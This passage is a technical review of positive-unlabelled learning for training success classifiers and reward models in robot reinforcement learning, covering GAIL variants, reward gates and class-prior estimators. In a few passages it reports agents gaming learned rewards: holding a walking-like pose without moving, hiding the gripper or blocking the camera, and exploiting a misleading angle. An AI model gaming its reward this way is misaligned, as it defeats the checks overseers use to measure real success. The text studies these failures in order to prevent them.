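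Because of the later decline, a developer who keeps the final policy may get one much worse than the best policy from the run. Picking out that earlier policy requires some measure of true success, which the learned reward was supposed to replace.

### What the discriminator learned

For the lifting task, Xu and Denil also tracked the probability of success that each discriminator assigned to states. Both GAIL with augmentation and nn-PUGAIL gave held-out failures a probability near 0%. GAIL's discriminator kept classifying its training demonstrations as successes, but its scores for held-out demonstrations fell during training. The nn-PUGAIL discriminator gave both sets of demonstrations 100%.

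GAIL's falling scores on the held-out demonstrations are a direct sign that its discriminator was memorising. This may also explain why its agent stopped improving, since the agent's own successes, like those demonstrations, are new to the discriminator.

The nn-PUGAIL discriminator classified more of the agent's states as successes as the policy improved. By the end, the share roughly matched η̂, which was 0.5. Xu and Denil count this as a correct estimate of the class prior, but the match doesn't show how often the agent was succeeding, because the PU loss would produce it for a range of true shares. If half of the visited states are successes, the ideal PU classifier scores each success 1 and every other state 0, so the average is 0.5. If 80% are successes, it scores each success 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.625, and the average is again 0.5.

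The scores for held-out states are better evidence, because their true labels were known. Xu and Denil used them to compare several values of η̂ on lifting. With a low η̂, the discriminator classified nearly everything as a failure, and with a high one it classified nearly everything as a success. At 0.5 it classified both held-out sets correctly, and the policy also performed best. The benefit of PU learning on this task depended on tuning η̂, which ordinary GAIL doesn't have.

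### A gate in front of a fixed reward model

PU learning can also limit how much an agent exploits a fixed reward model. In Xu and Denil's second set of experiments, the reward model was a network trained to predict the true reward from images and then frozen. A classifier called the gate kept training alongside the agent, with the reward model's training states as its positives, and blocked the reward for any state it scored at 0.5 or below.

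This setup needs much more supervision than a set of success photographs. The reward model trained on 50 recorded attempts each for walking and lifting and 200 for stacking, with every state annotated with its true reward. At 400 steps per attempt, that is about 20,000 annotated states for lifting and 80,000 for stacking. The attempts came from every stage of an agent's training, from random movement to expert performance.

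Without a gate, the agents found several ways to cheat:

- The walking figure held a pose that looked like walking but didn't move.
- The lifting arm dropped the banana and still collected a high reward, because its gripper was out of the camera's view.
- The stacking arm blocked the camera so that none of the objects were visible.

The gate with the non-negative PU loss, called nn-PURL, withheld the reward in these cases. On lifting, nn-PURL was the only method in the comparison whose agents performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward. On stacking, nn-PURL reached optimal performance, while a gate trained with PN labels started equally well but then levelled off and got worse.

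Xu and Denil also tried an ensemble, which takes the lowest prediction from several reward models. On the walking task it beat a single model at first, but the policy soon deteriorated. All the models had trained on the same kind of data, so none was reliable in the unfamiliar states the agent found.

Both simpler methods failed on lifting. The ungated model predicted too much reward, and the PN gate allowed too little. The PN gate's error comes from the familiar labeling problem: as the agent spends more time in states where the reward model is accurate, more of those states are labeled unreliable.

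However, the formula for the ideal PU classifier doesn't fully explain why nn-PURL avoided this. Suppose that 20% of the annotated states and 60% of the agent's states show the banana in the air. The PN gate's ideal score for those states is 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25, so it blocks the reward. With η̂ = 0.5, the ideal PU score is 0.5 × 0.2 ÷ 0.6 = 0.17, so the PU gate should block it too. The method's main assumption, that the annotated states are a random sample of the reliable states the agent visits, doesn't hold here. The real gate probably stayed open because the floor limited how sharply the classifier could separate the annotated states from the agent's, or because the network gave similar scores to similar images.

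For the book robot, such a gate could reject the angle that a fixed classifier mistakes for success, provided the angle looks unlike anything in the annotated data. It could also reject a correct placement that nobody had annotated, so the gate suits tasks where recorded attempts already cover most of the good outcomes.

### Tests by other groups

Żołna and colleagues tested the unbiased PU loss on a fixed set of stored, unlabelled robot attempts. They set η̂, the assumed share of successes, to 0.5 throughout and ran three seeds. PU learning raised the average return from 173 to 214 on the Slide task and from 232 to 257 on Stack Banana, closing roughly a third of the gap to agents trained on the true reward. Without it, performance fell on three of the four arm tasks. About a quarter of the stored attempts were successful, so 0.5 was probably well above the true share, at least when counted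 by attempts. The results support using PU learning to label stored data, but they don't show whether it works for an agent whose success rate keeps rising.

The largest independent test is in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, which includes the PUGAIL loss as one of seven ways to regularize the discriminator, or discourage it from fitting its training data too closely. The study covers ten tasks, five with simulated walking or running bodies and five with a simulated hand, and each agent had 11 demonstrations.

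Spectral normalization, which limits how sharply a network's output can change with its input, gave the best results overall. The standard techniques of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and weight decay, which keeps the network's weights small, did almost as well. Both matched a penalty designed for adversarial training. None of these methods changes the labels or uses a class prior.

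The first comparison was somewhat unfair to PUGAIL because most settings were chosen at random, and PUGAIL works best when the discriminator's learning rate is 100 to 300 times lower than the best rate for the agent. The team therefore ran a second comparison with 30 seeds and well-chosen settings, tuning the discriminator's learning rate separately for each regularizer. None of the regularizers helped much on the four easiest tasks. Spectral normalization was among the best methods on all but two tasks, and PUGAIL beat it on both of those.

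Those two tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail, were the only ones with human demonstrations. They are probably the most relevant to success classifiers, whose examples also come from people, but two tasks are a small sample. The people could stop whenever they judged the task complete, while the agent's attempts always lasted 200 steps. Some of the hammering demonstrations had such low returns that the team suspected they were failures. The human states were therefore not a random sample of the agent's successes, so PU learning seems to have helped even though the data violated its main assumption.

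In the same study, the version with a floor did better on the walking and running tasks, but the version without one did much better on the hand tasks. An η̂ of 0.7 worked well on most tasks, although it was the highest value tested. The discriminators used measurements such as joint angles instead of images, so these results don't cover the setting where Xu and Denil found the largest gains.

Wang, Du and Xu (2023) object more directly in *Unlabeled Imperfect Demonstrations in Adversarial Imitation Learning*. They argue that PU-GAIL may stabilise training but can't raise the best performance an agent can reach, because it still treats every demonstration as a positive, so the agent learns to copy poor ones too. In their tests on three simulated walking and running tasks, with a mix of good and bad demonstrations, PU-GAIL performed about as well as its baseline and sometimes worse.

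Their own method, UID, reverses the roles by treating the demonstrations as the unlabelled mixture. It assumes some resemble the agent's current behaviour and gives more credit to the rest. Early in training, the agent resembles the bad demonstrations, so the good ones have more influence. UID beat ordinary GAIL on all three tasks with both kinds of bad demonstration they tried.

The objection points to a real limit, but it applies less to success classifiers. A person can check 80 photographs of a bookshelf much more easily than 80 recordings of a whole movement. If a few photographs showed a book about to fall, PU learning would make the error worse in one respect, because it would also subtract the loss on those images from the estimated loss on failures. The argument about the best reachable performance matters less when training fails long before reaching it, as GAIL's did on stacking.

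### Few recent tests of a changing reward

Researchers have since used the idea of positive and unlabelled data more often than they have tested PU losses on a reward that changes as the agent learns. Few have directly replicated Xu and Denil's image experiments.

Recent robotics papers mostly apply PU learning to related problems. *Skill-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning Acceleration from Heterogeneous Demonstrations* (2024) builds on Xu and Denil's work, but uses PU learning to extract reusable skills from a few expert demonstrations and a larger set of general ones that are easier to collect. *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (2024) learns which states a robot must avoid. Its positives are the permitted states in the demonstrations, and its unlabelled data are the states its policy visits, which may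 be permitted or forbidden. It first picks out states that are reliably forbidden, then trains an ordinary classifier with them, rather than subtracting a loss.

*Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling* uses the non-negative PU loss to train a classifier that judges whether an agent can reach a goal from a given state. The agent's training then samples reachable goals more often, which improved performance on one simulated-hand task by nearly 50% over the baseline. The classifier's only input is the agent's estimate of an action's value, a single number, so it has little opportunity to memorise irrelevant details. However, the classifier's output isn't used as a reward, and the agent learns from a fixed dataset.

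Language-model researchers have adapted the idea to user feedback. In *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a reward model on actions such as copying a response. Copied responses count as positives, but users may also have been satisfied with responses they didn't copy.

The ImplicitRM paper argues that standard PU methods fail when the positive labels come from users copying responses, because users copy some kinds of response much more often than others. Suppose that 80% of responses of each kind are good, and that users copy 90% of good factual answers but only 5% of good conversational replies. Then 29% of the uncopied factual answers are good, compared with 79% of the uncopied conversational replies. A single class prior would be wrong for both groups. ImplicitRM instead estimates, for each response, the probability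 that the user likes it and the probability that the user is inclined to give feedback.

This method has a weakness similar to the problem of the robot that prefers slot A. A copy shows only that both conditions hold, so we can estimate only the product of the two probabilities directly from the data. The combined training loss also stays the same if the two estimates are swapped. The proof that the method is unbiased assumes that the method has already separated the two probabilities correctly.

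Wang, Yang and colleagues report that their reward models are accurate and that language models improve when trained with them. Their experiments simulate user feedback from datasets with known ratings. The reward model finishes training before reinforcement learning begins, so the language model's improvement never changes the share of positives in the reward model's data.

*Positive-Unlabeled Reinforcement Learning Distillation for On-Premise Small Models* (2026) studies a setting closer to that of an agent learning from its own states. For each prompt, one answer from a large teacher model is the positive, and the small student model's own answers are unlabelled. The student scores its own answers with the teacher's answer as a reference, and training updates the student using the resulting ranking. The method has no separate reward model, so good results wouldn't show that a PU loss can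 keep a retrained classifier accurate.

### Correcting labels or regularizing the network?

In principle, PU learning improves the reward by no longer counting the agent's successes as failures. It also makes it harder for the discriminator to separate the two groups of images perfectly, which can help even when no successes are mislabelled.

The correction can raise the scores of failures, most clearly early in training. Suppose that no visited state is a success yet, and the discriminator correctly scores the examples 0.99 and the visited states 0.01. With η̂ = 0.5, the failure estimate is 0.01 − 0.5 × 4.61 = −2.29. This is below the floor, so the algorithm takes a reversed step, which raises the scores of the visited states.

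If the examples' scores stay at 0.99, the estimate returns to zero only when the visited states have an average loss of about 2.3. The network could reach that by scoring all of them 0.9, or by scoring half of them 0.99 and the rest near 0. In the preprint, Xu and Denil similarly describe the PU loss as a regularizer that encourages the classifier to label some proportion of the unlabelled data positive. The loss doesn't determine which states are labelled positive, but they would probably be the ones that most resemble the demonstrations, such as images of the gripper close to the banana.

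False positives on partly completed attempts would reward progress before the agent can complete the task, which may be one reason nn-PUGAIL learned faster on lifting. Held-out failures scored near zero, which suggests that the extra reward didn't go to obvious failures. Any such speedup would come from these false positives, not from removing false negatives.

Another experiment by Xu and Denil also points to regularization. They changed the irrelevant objects in the lifting task from 5-centimetre cubes in the demonstrations to blocks of 4 by 4 by 8 centimetres in the agent's practice. A discriminator can use this small difference to tell the demonstrations from the practice. The PU methods still beat their PN counterparts, and nn-PURL stayed close to optimal.

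The floor better explains that result, because it protects against perfect separation. Label correction can't explain it, because the ideal PU and PN classifiers both score every visited state 0 when a visible difference separates the groups.

The correct labels probably matter too. In the grid-world experiment by Żołna, Saharia and colleagues, removing true successes from the negatives cut the experience needed at least tenfold. On stacking, GAIL with augmentation began to overfit only after 10 million steps, when the agent had had time to improve, which also fits this explanation. But longer training alone can also make a discriminator memorise more. The two effects are hard to separate because mislabelled successes encourage memorising.

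The tuned values of η̂ are hard to interpret as estimates of the class prior. Walking had the lowest value, 0.25, although it was the easiest task and the agents became nearly expert at it. Stacking, the hardest task, had the highest value, 0.7. If 80% of the states in the walking agent's buffer eventually resembled the expert's, the ideal PU score for those states would be 0.25 ÷ 0.8 = 0.31. Ordinary GAIL would give them 0.56, so the correction would lower the reward for success at that stage.

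Xu and Denil also note that the best η̂ depends on the number of demonstrations as well as on the task. More demonstrations are harder for the classifier to memorise, but they don't directly change the class prior, which is the share of the robot's states that are successes. In searching over η̂, Xu and Denil were therefore probably also tuning the strength of regularization, so the value that trains the best policy may differ from the true class prior.

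## How can the share of successes be estimated while it changes?

η is the share of visited states that are successes, and it can differ greatly from the share of attempts that succeed, which is how people usually track a robot's progress. Suppose every attempt lasts 100 steps, 60% of attempts succeed, and the book is on the shelf for the last 10 steps of each successful one. Then 6 in every 100 visited states are successes, so η is 0.06. If the classifier samples from the whole history of a run in which the success rate rose steadily from 0 to 60%, the average success rate is 30% and η is 0.03.

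η depends on the length of the attempts as much as on the success rate. If the robot shelves the book early and leaves it there for 80 steps, the same 60% success rate gives an η of 0.48. If a successful attempt ends after 20 steps with a single success state, while failed attempts run for 100, η is about 0.01. Moving a fraction c of the successes out of the buffer once they are confirmed also lowers η, to (1 − c)η/(1 − cη), as Wang and colleagues show in their benchmark of PU methods.

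### What a wrong value costs

Suppose again that the robot's successes match the examples and that no failure looks like a success. With unlimited data, the PU loss at a successful state is proportional to

−η̂ log D − (η − η̂) log(1 − D)

If η̂ is too low, the smallest loss is at D = η̂/η. With a true share of 0.4 and an assumed share of 0.2, a shelved book scores 0.5. PN training would give it 1/(1 + η), or 0.71. PU learning therefore scores successes lower than PN training does whenever

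η̂ < η/(1 + η)

When η is 0.4, this break-even value is 0.29, which leaves a fair margin for error. When η is 0.06, it is 0.057, so an estimate only 6% too low makes PU learning the worse choice. PN training is almost right when successes are rare, so correcting it helps little and can easily do harm.

If η̂ is too high, the second term changes sign and the unbiased loss falls without limit as D approaches 1. The floor in the non-negative loss prevents this, but it also stops the loss from penalising high scores on many failures. With scores capped at 0.99, a fraction (η̂ − η)/(1 − η) of the failures can score as high as a success before the failure estimate rises above zero. If the true share is 0.4 and the assumed share is 0.6, this fraction is one third.

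The break-even value never exceeds 0.5, so an η̂ of 0.5 or more never gives successes a lower ideal score than PN training. This may partly explain why values of 0.5 and 0.7 did well in imitation experiments, even where they were poor estimates of the true share. However, values this high produce more false positives early in training.

*A Unified and Stable Risk Minimization Framework for Weakly Supervised Learning* (2025) replaces the floor with a different correction, which it describes as robust to moderate errors in the class prior. But an agent's share of successes can grow 120-fold in one run, from 0.005 to 0.6.

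### Why the images alone can't settle it

Developers can't choose η̂ by comparing losses on held-out data, as they would with other settings, because two useless solutions minimize the loss whatever the images show. Nakajima and Sugiyama (2021), in *Positive-Unlabeled Classification under Class-Prior Shift*, point out the solution that sets η̂ to 0 and classifies everything as a failure. *A Variational Approach for Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data* (2019) gives the opposite one, which sets η̂ to 1 and classifies everything as a success.

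Changing the loss does not remove the difficulty, because the data determine only the largest share of successes that fits them. Suppose 400 of 1,000 visited images look like the success examples. All 400 may be successes, or 300 may be successes while the other 100 show a book that looks properly shelved but is about to slide off. The images are the same in both cases, so they fit any share from 0 to 0.4.

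To treat that maximum as the true share, estimators need an assumption called irreducibility: the failures contain no hidden share of the success distribution. Formally, it must be impossible to write the failure density as

p₋(s) = κ p₊(s) + (1 − κ) q(s)

with κ above zero and q some other density. If a share κ is hidden there, the best possible estimate is η + κ(1 − η) instead of η.

Near misses make this assumption less reliable, particularly early in training. If 2% of failures are indistinguishable from successes when η is 0.005, the estimate is 0.025, five times too high. With the same 2% and an η of 0.4, the estimate is 0.41, an error that hardly matters.

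Irreducibility allows some overlap between successes and failures, because an estimator needs only one kind of success that no failure resembles, and enough data to find it. Suppose leaning books resemble good placements in slot A, but no failure resembles a good placement in slot B. The estimator can then recover the share of successes from slot B alone, provided that the robot uses the two slots in the same proportions as the examples.

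### Three ways to estimate the share

*Mixture Proportion Estimation via Kernel Embedding of Distributions* (Ramaswamy, Scott and Tewari, 2016) tests candidate shares by subtraction. In the late bookshelf sample, a candidate of 0.3 removes 300 of the 400 shelved books and leaves 100 shelved books and 600 other images, which is a possible set of failures. A candidate of 0.5 leaves −100 shelved books, which is impossible. The estimate is the largest candidate that leaves a possible remainder.

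The method does this without identifying what any image shows. It represents each dataset as an average in a space of features, using a kernel, which is a function that measures how similar two data points are. For each candidate share, it measures the distance from the remainder to the nearest point that a weighted mix of the real data could produce. This distance stays near zero up to the true share and then increases. Under a condition somewhat stronger than irreducibility, the error shrinks with the square root of the size of the smaller dataset, which for the book robot is the 80 success examples.

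Bekker and Davis's TIcE method (*Estimating the Class Prior in Positive and Unlabeled Data*, 2018) estimates c, the labelled fraction of successes in Elkan and Noto's single-dataset setup. It uses a decision tree, which splits the data into regions with a series of simple questions. If 80 of the 400 successes are labelled, about a fifth of the images in any region that holds only successes are labelled too. Failures are never labelled, so a region that includes them has a lower labelled fraction. The highest labelled fraction in any region is therefore a lower bound on c. Dividing the number of labels by this bound gives an upper bound on the number of successes, here 80 ÷ 0.2 = 400.

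A region can also have many labels by luck. To allow for this, TIcE searches one part of the data for regions with a high share of labels, measures that share in another part, and subtracts a margin for error. Under its default rule for 1,000 images, a region of 100 images with 20 labels gives a lower bound on c of 0.12 instead of 0.20, which raises the upper limit from 400 successes to 667. TIcE keeps the highest of many such lower bounds, so the result isn't a guaranteed limit, but Bekker and Davis argue that it is closer to the true value in practice. They found TIcE about as accurate as the best alternatives and ten times faster.

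*Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduces best-bin estimation, which uses the scores of a classifier trained to separate success examples from visited states. Suppose 90% of held-out examples score above some threshold, but only 36% of visited states do. If the robot's successes resemble the examples, 90% of them also score above the threshold. Those high-scoring successes make up at most 36% of visited states, so η, the share of successes, is at most 0.36 ÷ 0.90 = 0.40.

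*Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026), which uses this estimator, writes out what the ratio contains:

ratio = η + (1 − η) × (share of failures above the threshold) ÷ (share of successes above it)

If 2% of the failures also score above the threshold, the true share is about 0.39. A higher threshold usually lets in fewer failures but leaves fewer examples to count. Garg and colleagues choose the threshold with the lowest upper confidence limit, which balances these two effects.

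The estimate is rough when there are few examples. If the person holds back 40 of the 80 photographs, the estimate of 0.40 could be off by up to about 0.14 at 90% confidence, according to the paper's error bound. Unlimited visited states would only reduce that to about 0.10, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 40 photographs. The bound is conservative, so the typical error should be smaller.

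Garg and colleagues compared the methods on image datasets in which half of the unlabelled examples were positive. The table gives the average error in each method's estimate of that share. The method in the last column alternates between estimating the share and retraining the classifier.

| Task | Kernel | TIcE | Best-bin | Best-bin with retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, five classes against the other five | 0.168 | 0.251 | 0.091 | 0.026 |
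| CIFAR-10, dogs against cats | 0.331 | 0.286 | 0.176 | 0.078 |
| Handwritten digits, 0–4 against 5–9 | 0.029 | 0.056 | 0.032 | 0.024 |

The plain best-bin results overstate how well the method works because Garg and colleagues used true labels to decide when to stop training the classifier. Every method did worst on dogs and cats, which are probably the closest comparison to successes and near misses.

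All three estimators can also fail badly when the robot's successes don't match the examples. In the earlier two-slot case, half of the photographs show slot B, but the robot never uses it. No visited state resembles those photographs, so the largest share of the example distribution that fits the data is zero, although the true share of successes is 0.8. Best-bin estimation is especially vulnerable because it relies on the highest classifier scores, which go to B.

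Occasional use of B helps only a little. If 60% of the visited states show a book in A, 10% show one in B and 30% are failures, the estimate is 0.1 ÷ 0.5 = 0.2, but the true share is 0.7. With that estimate, PU learning scores a perfect placement in A at 0.17, compared with 0.45 from PN training.

### Following the share as it moves

The simplest policy is to keep η̂ constant, as Xu and Denil did. The table shows the ideal effect of holding η̂ at 0.3 throughout a run.

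| True share, η | Success score, PN | Success score, PU | Failures that could score as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 30% |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 22% |
| 0.3 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0% |
| 0.6 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0% |

The constant is too generous at first and too strict later. Once η passes 0.43, PN training would score successes higher.

A schedule that raises η̂ during training, like the one Guo and colleagues used for GANs, avoids this only if the agent learns at the expected pace. If the robot gets stuck before its first success and the schedule reaches 0.5, half of its failures can score as successes. A safer schedule would follow measured progress. A person could watch 20 attempts every hour, record how many succeed and how long each success lasts, and work out the share of successful states. The system would then average these shares over the buffer, weighting each period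 by its share of the classifier's batches.

A running estimate replaces the person with one of the estimators above. Best-bin estimation is a natural candidate because the system already has a classifier, but Garg and colleagues found that its estimate is often close to 1 early in training, because a classifier that can't yet separate the two groups gives them similar scores. If the agent has no successes, the true share is 0, so the error is close to its maximum. They also found that the estimates get worse again later, when the classifier memorises the unlabelled positives as negatives.

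Their remedy starts with ordinary PN training, for 100 passes through the data in the main experiments. On each later pass, the method estimates η̂ on held-out data, discards that share of the unlabelled examples from the top of the ranking, and treats the rest as negatives. This resembles the AGILE filter described earlier, but the fraction kept is reset to 1 − η̂ on each pass instead of staying fixed at ρ.

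A robot's new attempts are held-out data until the classifier trains on them. A system could therefore estimate the share of successes in new attempts before adding them to the training data. It would still need to hold back some of the success examples from training.

### Estimators built for a changing share

*Prior Shift Estimation for Positive Unlabeled Data* (Mielniczuk, Rejchel and Teisseyre, 2025) estimates the share of successes in a new dataset by comparing it with an older one. For example, a feature might average 1 over successes and 0 over failures. Its average would be 0 in an early buffer with no successes, and a later buffer where it averages 0.4 would contain 40% successes. The paper's estimator, TCPU, makes the same comparison in a kernel's feature space and adjusts for any successes in the older data.

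This suits an agent in one respect, since the older dataset can come from the start of the run, when the share of successes is known to be close to zero. But the method assumes that successes and failures each keep the same distribution and only their proportions change. A robot's failures change a great deal as it learns, and the estimator counts their progress towards the goal as success. If later failures are near misses that average 0.3 on the feature, the estimated share is 0.3 for a buffer with no successes and 0.58 for one with 40% successes.

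In tests on CIFAR-10 where the share rose from 0.1 to 0.8, TCPU's average error was 0.02. But the image tests made the task easier by keeping the 30 features most correlated with the true classes, and a robot system wouldn't know those classes. Mielniczuk and colleagues also shifted the positives in synthetic data, and errors stayed small for slight shifts but grew for larger ones. They didn't report a matching test with shifted negatives, which would be more informative about a learning agent.

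Speed is a smaller concern. TCPU compares every pair of data points, so it slows sharply as the sample grows. It took 84 seconds for 2,000 synthetic points and 55 minutes for 10,000. At the pace of the bookshelf run, 1,000 actions take about nine minutes, so a system could make regular estimates from a small sample.

The main competing method, by Nakajima and Sugiyama, also uses the lowest ratio between the unlabelled data and the positives. Mielniczuk and colleagues found that the method greatly overestimated the new share on CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits when the old share was 0.1, and returned values near zero when samples were small. Both problems are relevant to a robot, which starts with few successes and few examples.

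Other methods relax the assumption that only the proportions change. *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) learns from pairs of unlabelled datasets and allows the appearance of both classes to change, but it also needs a small pair of datasets from the new conditions. In a spam-filtering test, Hammoudeh and Lowd deliberately broke their own assumption that the negatives stay the same by drawing the legitimate emails largely from Enron in the training data and from a university server in the test data. Their methods still classified more accurately than the non-negative estimator. That is encouraging, but a classifier can stay accurate despite errors that would make an estimate of the share badly wrong.

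Work on data streams offers limited help. *Online Semi-Supervised Concept Drift Detection with Density Estimation* (2019) processes data in successive windows and checks for change, but when only positives have labels, it first trains a classifier that treats all the unlabelled data as negative. When the agent is skilled, many of the unlabelled states are successes, so this step reintroduces the original error of labelling successes as failures.

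### When the classifier confirms its own mistake

The classifier's average score on the visited states is not a useful running estimate of the share of successes, because it tends to match whatever η̂ the developer chose, as it did in Xu and Denil's lifting experiment. If a system starts with η̂ at 0.1 and keeps resetting it to the average score, η̂ stays at 0.1 even if the true share reaches 0.8.

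Counting the states that score above 0.5 works better, but only if η̂ is more than half of η. If η is 0.4 and η̂ is 0.25, every success scores 0.63, so the count gives the correct share of 0.4. But if η̂ is 0.15, every success scores 0.38 and the count is zero. The next classifier then trains with an η̂ of 0 and learns to classify every state as a failure.

Real classifiers add another bias, which dos Reis, de Sousa and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying With Only Positive Training Data*, work out. Suppose a classifier accepts 90% of successes and 5% of failures. When the true share is 0.4, it accepts 39% of states, which is nearly right. When the true share is 0.005, it still accepts 5.4%, about eleven times too many. The error grows in a straight line as the share moves away from the one value where false positives and false negatives cancel. A standard correction removes it:

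η̂ = (accepted share − false positive rate) ÷ (true positive rate − false positive rate)

Held-out success examples can supply the true positive rate, but the false positive rate requires labelled failures. A robot's early states could serve as the failures at first, though they provide little information about the near misses the robot produces later.

Best-bin estimation avoids the trap with low scores, because it uses only the ranking of states and a low η̂ ideally lowers every success's score by the same factor. It protects much less when the agent exploits the classifier. Suppose 10% of visited states are real successes and 30% show the book held at the lucky angle that fools the classifier. If both groups pass the threshold as often as the examples do, 36% of visited states score above it, and the estimate is again 0.40. With that value, the non-negative loss lets (0.4 − 0.1) ÷ 0.9,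 or a third, of the failures score as successes. The lucky-angle images make up that same share of the failures, so training no longer pushes their scores down. The agent keeps earning the reward, produces more of these images, and raises the next estimate further.

*Alternate Estimation of a Classifier and the Class-Prior* (2018) reports that its alternating method works better when the first guess is close to the true share. Starting each estimate from the previous one could therefore help while the share changes slowly, but would also carry earlier mistakes forward. The system needs information from outside this estimation loop to detect them.

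### Labelling a small random sample

A person can label a random sample of visited states to estimate the share of successes. This method needs no assumption about irreducibility or how well the examples match the robot's successes. Bekker and Davis list it as one of the standard ways to obtain a class prior, alongside domain knowledge and estimation from PU data.

If 40 of 100 sampled states are successes, the 95% confidence interval for the share is about 0.31 to 0.50. The lower end is still above 0.29, the break-even value for a true share of 0.4. If 6 of 100 are successes, the interval is 0.03 to 0.13, which is too wide to be useful. If the true share were 0.06, an η̂ of 0.03 would halve the score of every success, whereas PN training would give each success a score of 0.94.

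The table shows roughly how many labels it takes for the lower end of the interval to stay above break-even.

| True share, η | Success score, PN | Break-even η̂ | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.057 | 19,000 |
| 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 550 |
| 0.4 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 70 |
| 0.6 | 0.63 | 0.38 | 20 |

Estimating the share takes the least labeling when the correction matters most. A sensible procedure is to begin with PN training, label 100 random states from time to time, and switch to PU learning once successes make up perhaps a third of the sample. If none of the 100 is a success, the true share is probably below 3%, and PN training can continue.

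The sample has to come from the same data as the classifier's batches, and it should include states from many different attempts. A hundred consecutive images from one attempt may all show the same book in the same slot, so they carry little more information than one image. The 75 answers in Singh and colleagues' bookshelf run couldn't have provided this estimate, because the system asked about the highest-scoring states instead of random ones.

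A developer can also use the sample to check an automatic estimate. In the lucky-angle example, best-bin estimation gives 0.40, but a random sample of 100 states would contain about 10 successes, a share of about 0.10. A gap that large would show that the automatic estimate is too high. The person labelling the sample would also have marked about 30 of the misleading images as failures.

### Has anyone tried this with a learning agent?

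The papers that introduced the kernel, TIcE, best-bin and TCPU estimators tested them on fixed datasets, not on a success classifier that keeps training alongside an agent. TCPU's tests change the share, but only from one set value to another, and the estimate doesn't affect later data. Much of the newest PU research doesn't address a changing share. *Partial AUC Maximization from Positive-unlabeled Data* (2026), for example, assumes a known class prior and suggests estimating it from PU data when it is unknown.

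The closest tests inside reinforcement learning involve language models whose answers an automatic checker accepts or rejects. *Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Yet Noisy Rewards Under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and Liu, 2025) presents two ways to correct the training signal for the checker's mistakes. One needs only the false negative rate, the fraction of correct answers that the checker rejects. A small language model can estimate this rate during training by rechecking rejected answers. On mathematics problems, both corrections did better than uncorrected training. *Noise-corrected GRPO* also estimates how often rewards are wrong before correcting for the errors.

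These systems have a quantity that is easier to track than η. Their checker stays the same, so its false negative rate needn't rise just because the model gives more correct answers, whereas η rises by definition as a robot succeeds more often. But the recheck could also be used with robots. A vision-language model could label a random sample of visited states every few minutes, and a person could label a small part of that sample to measure the vision-language model's error rates.

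## What can be done without knowing the share of successes?

Several remedies work without an accurate value of η. Some discard visited states that may be mislabeled, or correct their labels. Others leave the wrong labels in place and limit what the classifier can learn from them.

### Training only on safe negatives

Yan, Schwing and Wang (2023), in *A Simple Solution for Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples*, avoid many false negatives by taking negatives only from attempts that are very unlikely to contain successes. Their method, TAILO, learns from stored attempts with two classifiers. The first is trained with the non-negative PU loss and scores every stored state. TAILO then averages the log-odds of these scores over each attempt and keeps the 80% of attempts with the lowest averages as "safe" negatives. The second classifier is trained on the success examples and the safe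 negatives, usually with the ordinary loss.

The first classifier still needs a rough estimate η̂, which Yan and colleagues set to 0.2. They report that other values made little difference. This is plausible because TAILO, like best-bin estimation, uses only a ranking, and a low η̂ has little effect on that ranking.

The share of attempts to keep matters more. In the tests that varied it, fewer than 5% of the stored attempts came from an expert, so the lowest-scoring 80% could easily exclude them all. An improving agent may succeed too often for this to work. Suppose 60 of every 100 attempts succeed, each attempt has 100 images, and a successful one ends with 10 images of a shelved book. The lowest-scoring 80 attempts must include at least 40 successful ones, so at least 5% of the "safe" images show a success, compared with 6% without any selection. Keeping only the lowest-scoring 40 could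 remove every success. TAILO therefore replaces η with an upper limit on the success rate of attempts, which a person can track more easily.

Averaging over an attempt's images can also hide a brief success. Suppose images of a shelved book have log-odds of 4.6, those of a distant book −4.6, and those of a book held near the slot −1. An attempt with 10 success images and 90 distant ones averages −3.7. A failed attempt with 60 images of the book held near the slot and 40 distant ones averages −2.4, so TAILO would rank the successful attempt as the safer negative. Like AGILE's filter, this selection can also discard the failures that the classifier mistakes for successes.

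Yan and colleagues tested TAILO with up to 500 success examples on four simulated tasks, such as opening a microwave. It did slightly better than the alternatives on three tasks and about equally well on the fourth. But TAILO also replaces reinforcement learning with a weighted form of imitation, and their ablations suggest that this change mattered most. Replacing the two-step procedure with a single unbiased PU loss reduced performance relatively little on most tasks, though the single loss failed when a simulated cheetah had to learn from a cheetah with a shorter body.

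A newer method doesn't use η̂. Zhao, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Noisy-Pair Robust Representation Alignment for Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, train a network to give similar internal representations to images that probably belong to the same class, while gradually revising the labels of the unlabelled images. They report that, without extra negatives or estimated parameters, the best earlier PU methods trailed fully supervised learning by 14.26% on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs. The new method could suit a success classifier, but good results on a fixed set of photographs wouldn't show that its revised labels stay accurate as an agent's states change.

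### Hiding differences that have nothing to do with success

The first images of an attempt contain almost no information about whether it will succeed. If a discriminator can tell a demonstration from the agent's attempt using these images, it must be relying on something irrelevant, such as the lighting or the starting positions of other objects. Żołna and colleagues found that a discriminator had memorised block positions, and proposed TRAIL, a method that uses this fact to train the discriminator not to rely on such differences.

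TRAIL sets aside the first 10 images of each demonstration and each of the agent's attempts. When the discriminator correctly identifies the source of at least half of a balanced sample of these images, TRAIL subtracts their classification loss from the usual loss, which trains the discriminator to make more mistakes on them. The developer doesn't have to list the irrelevant differences between demonstrations and attempts, and the method needs no class prior.

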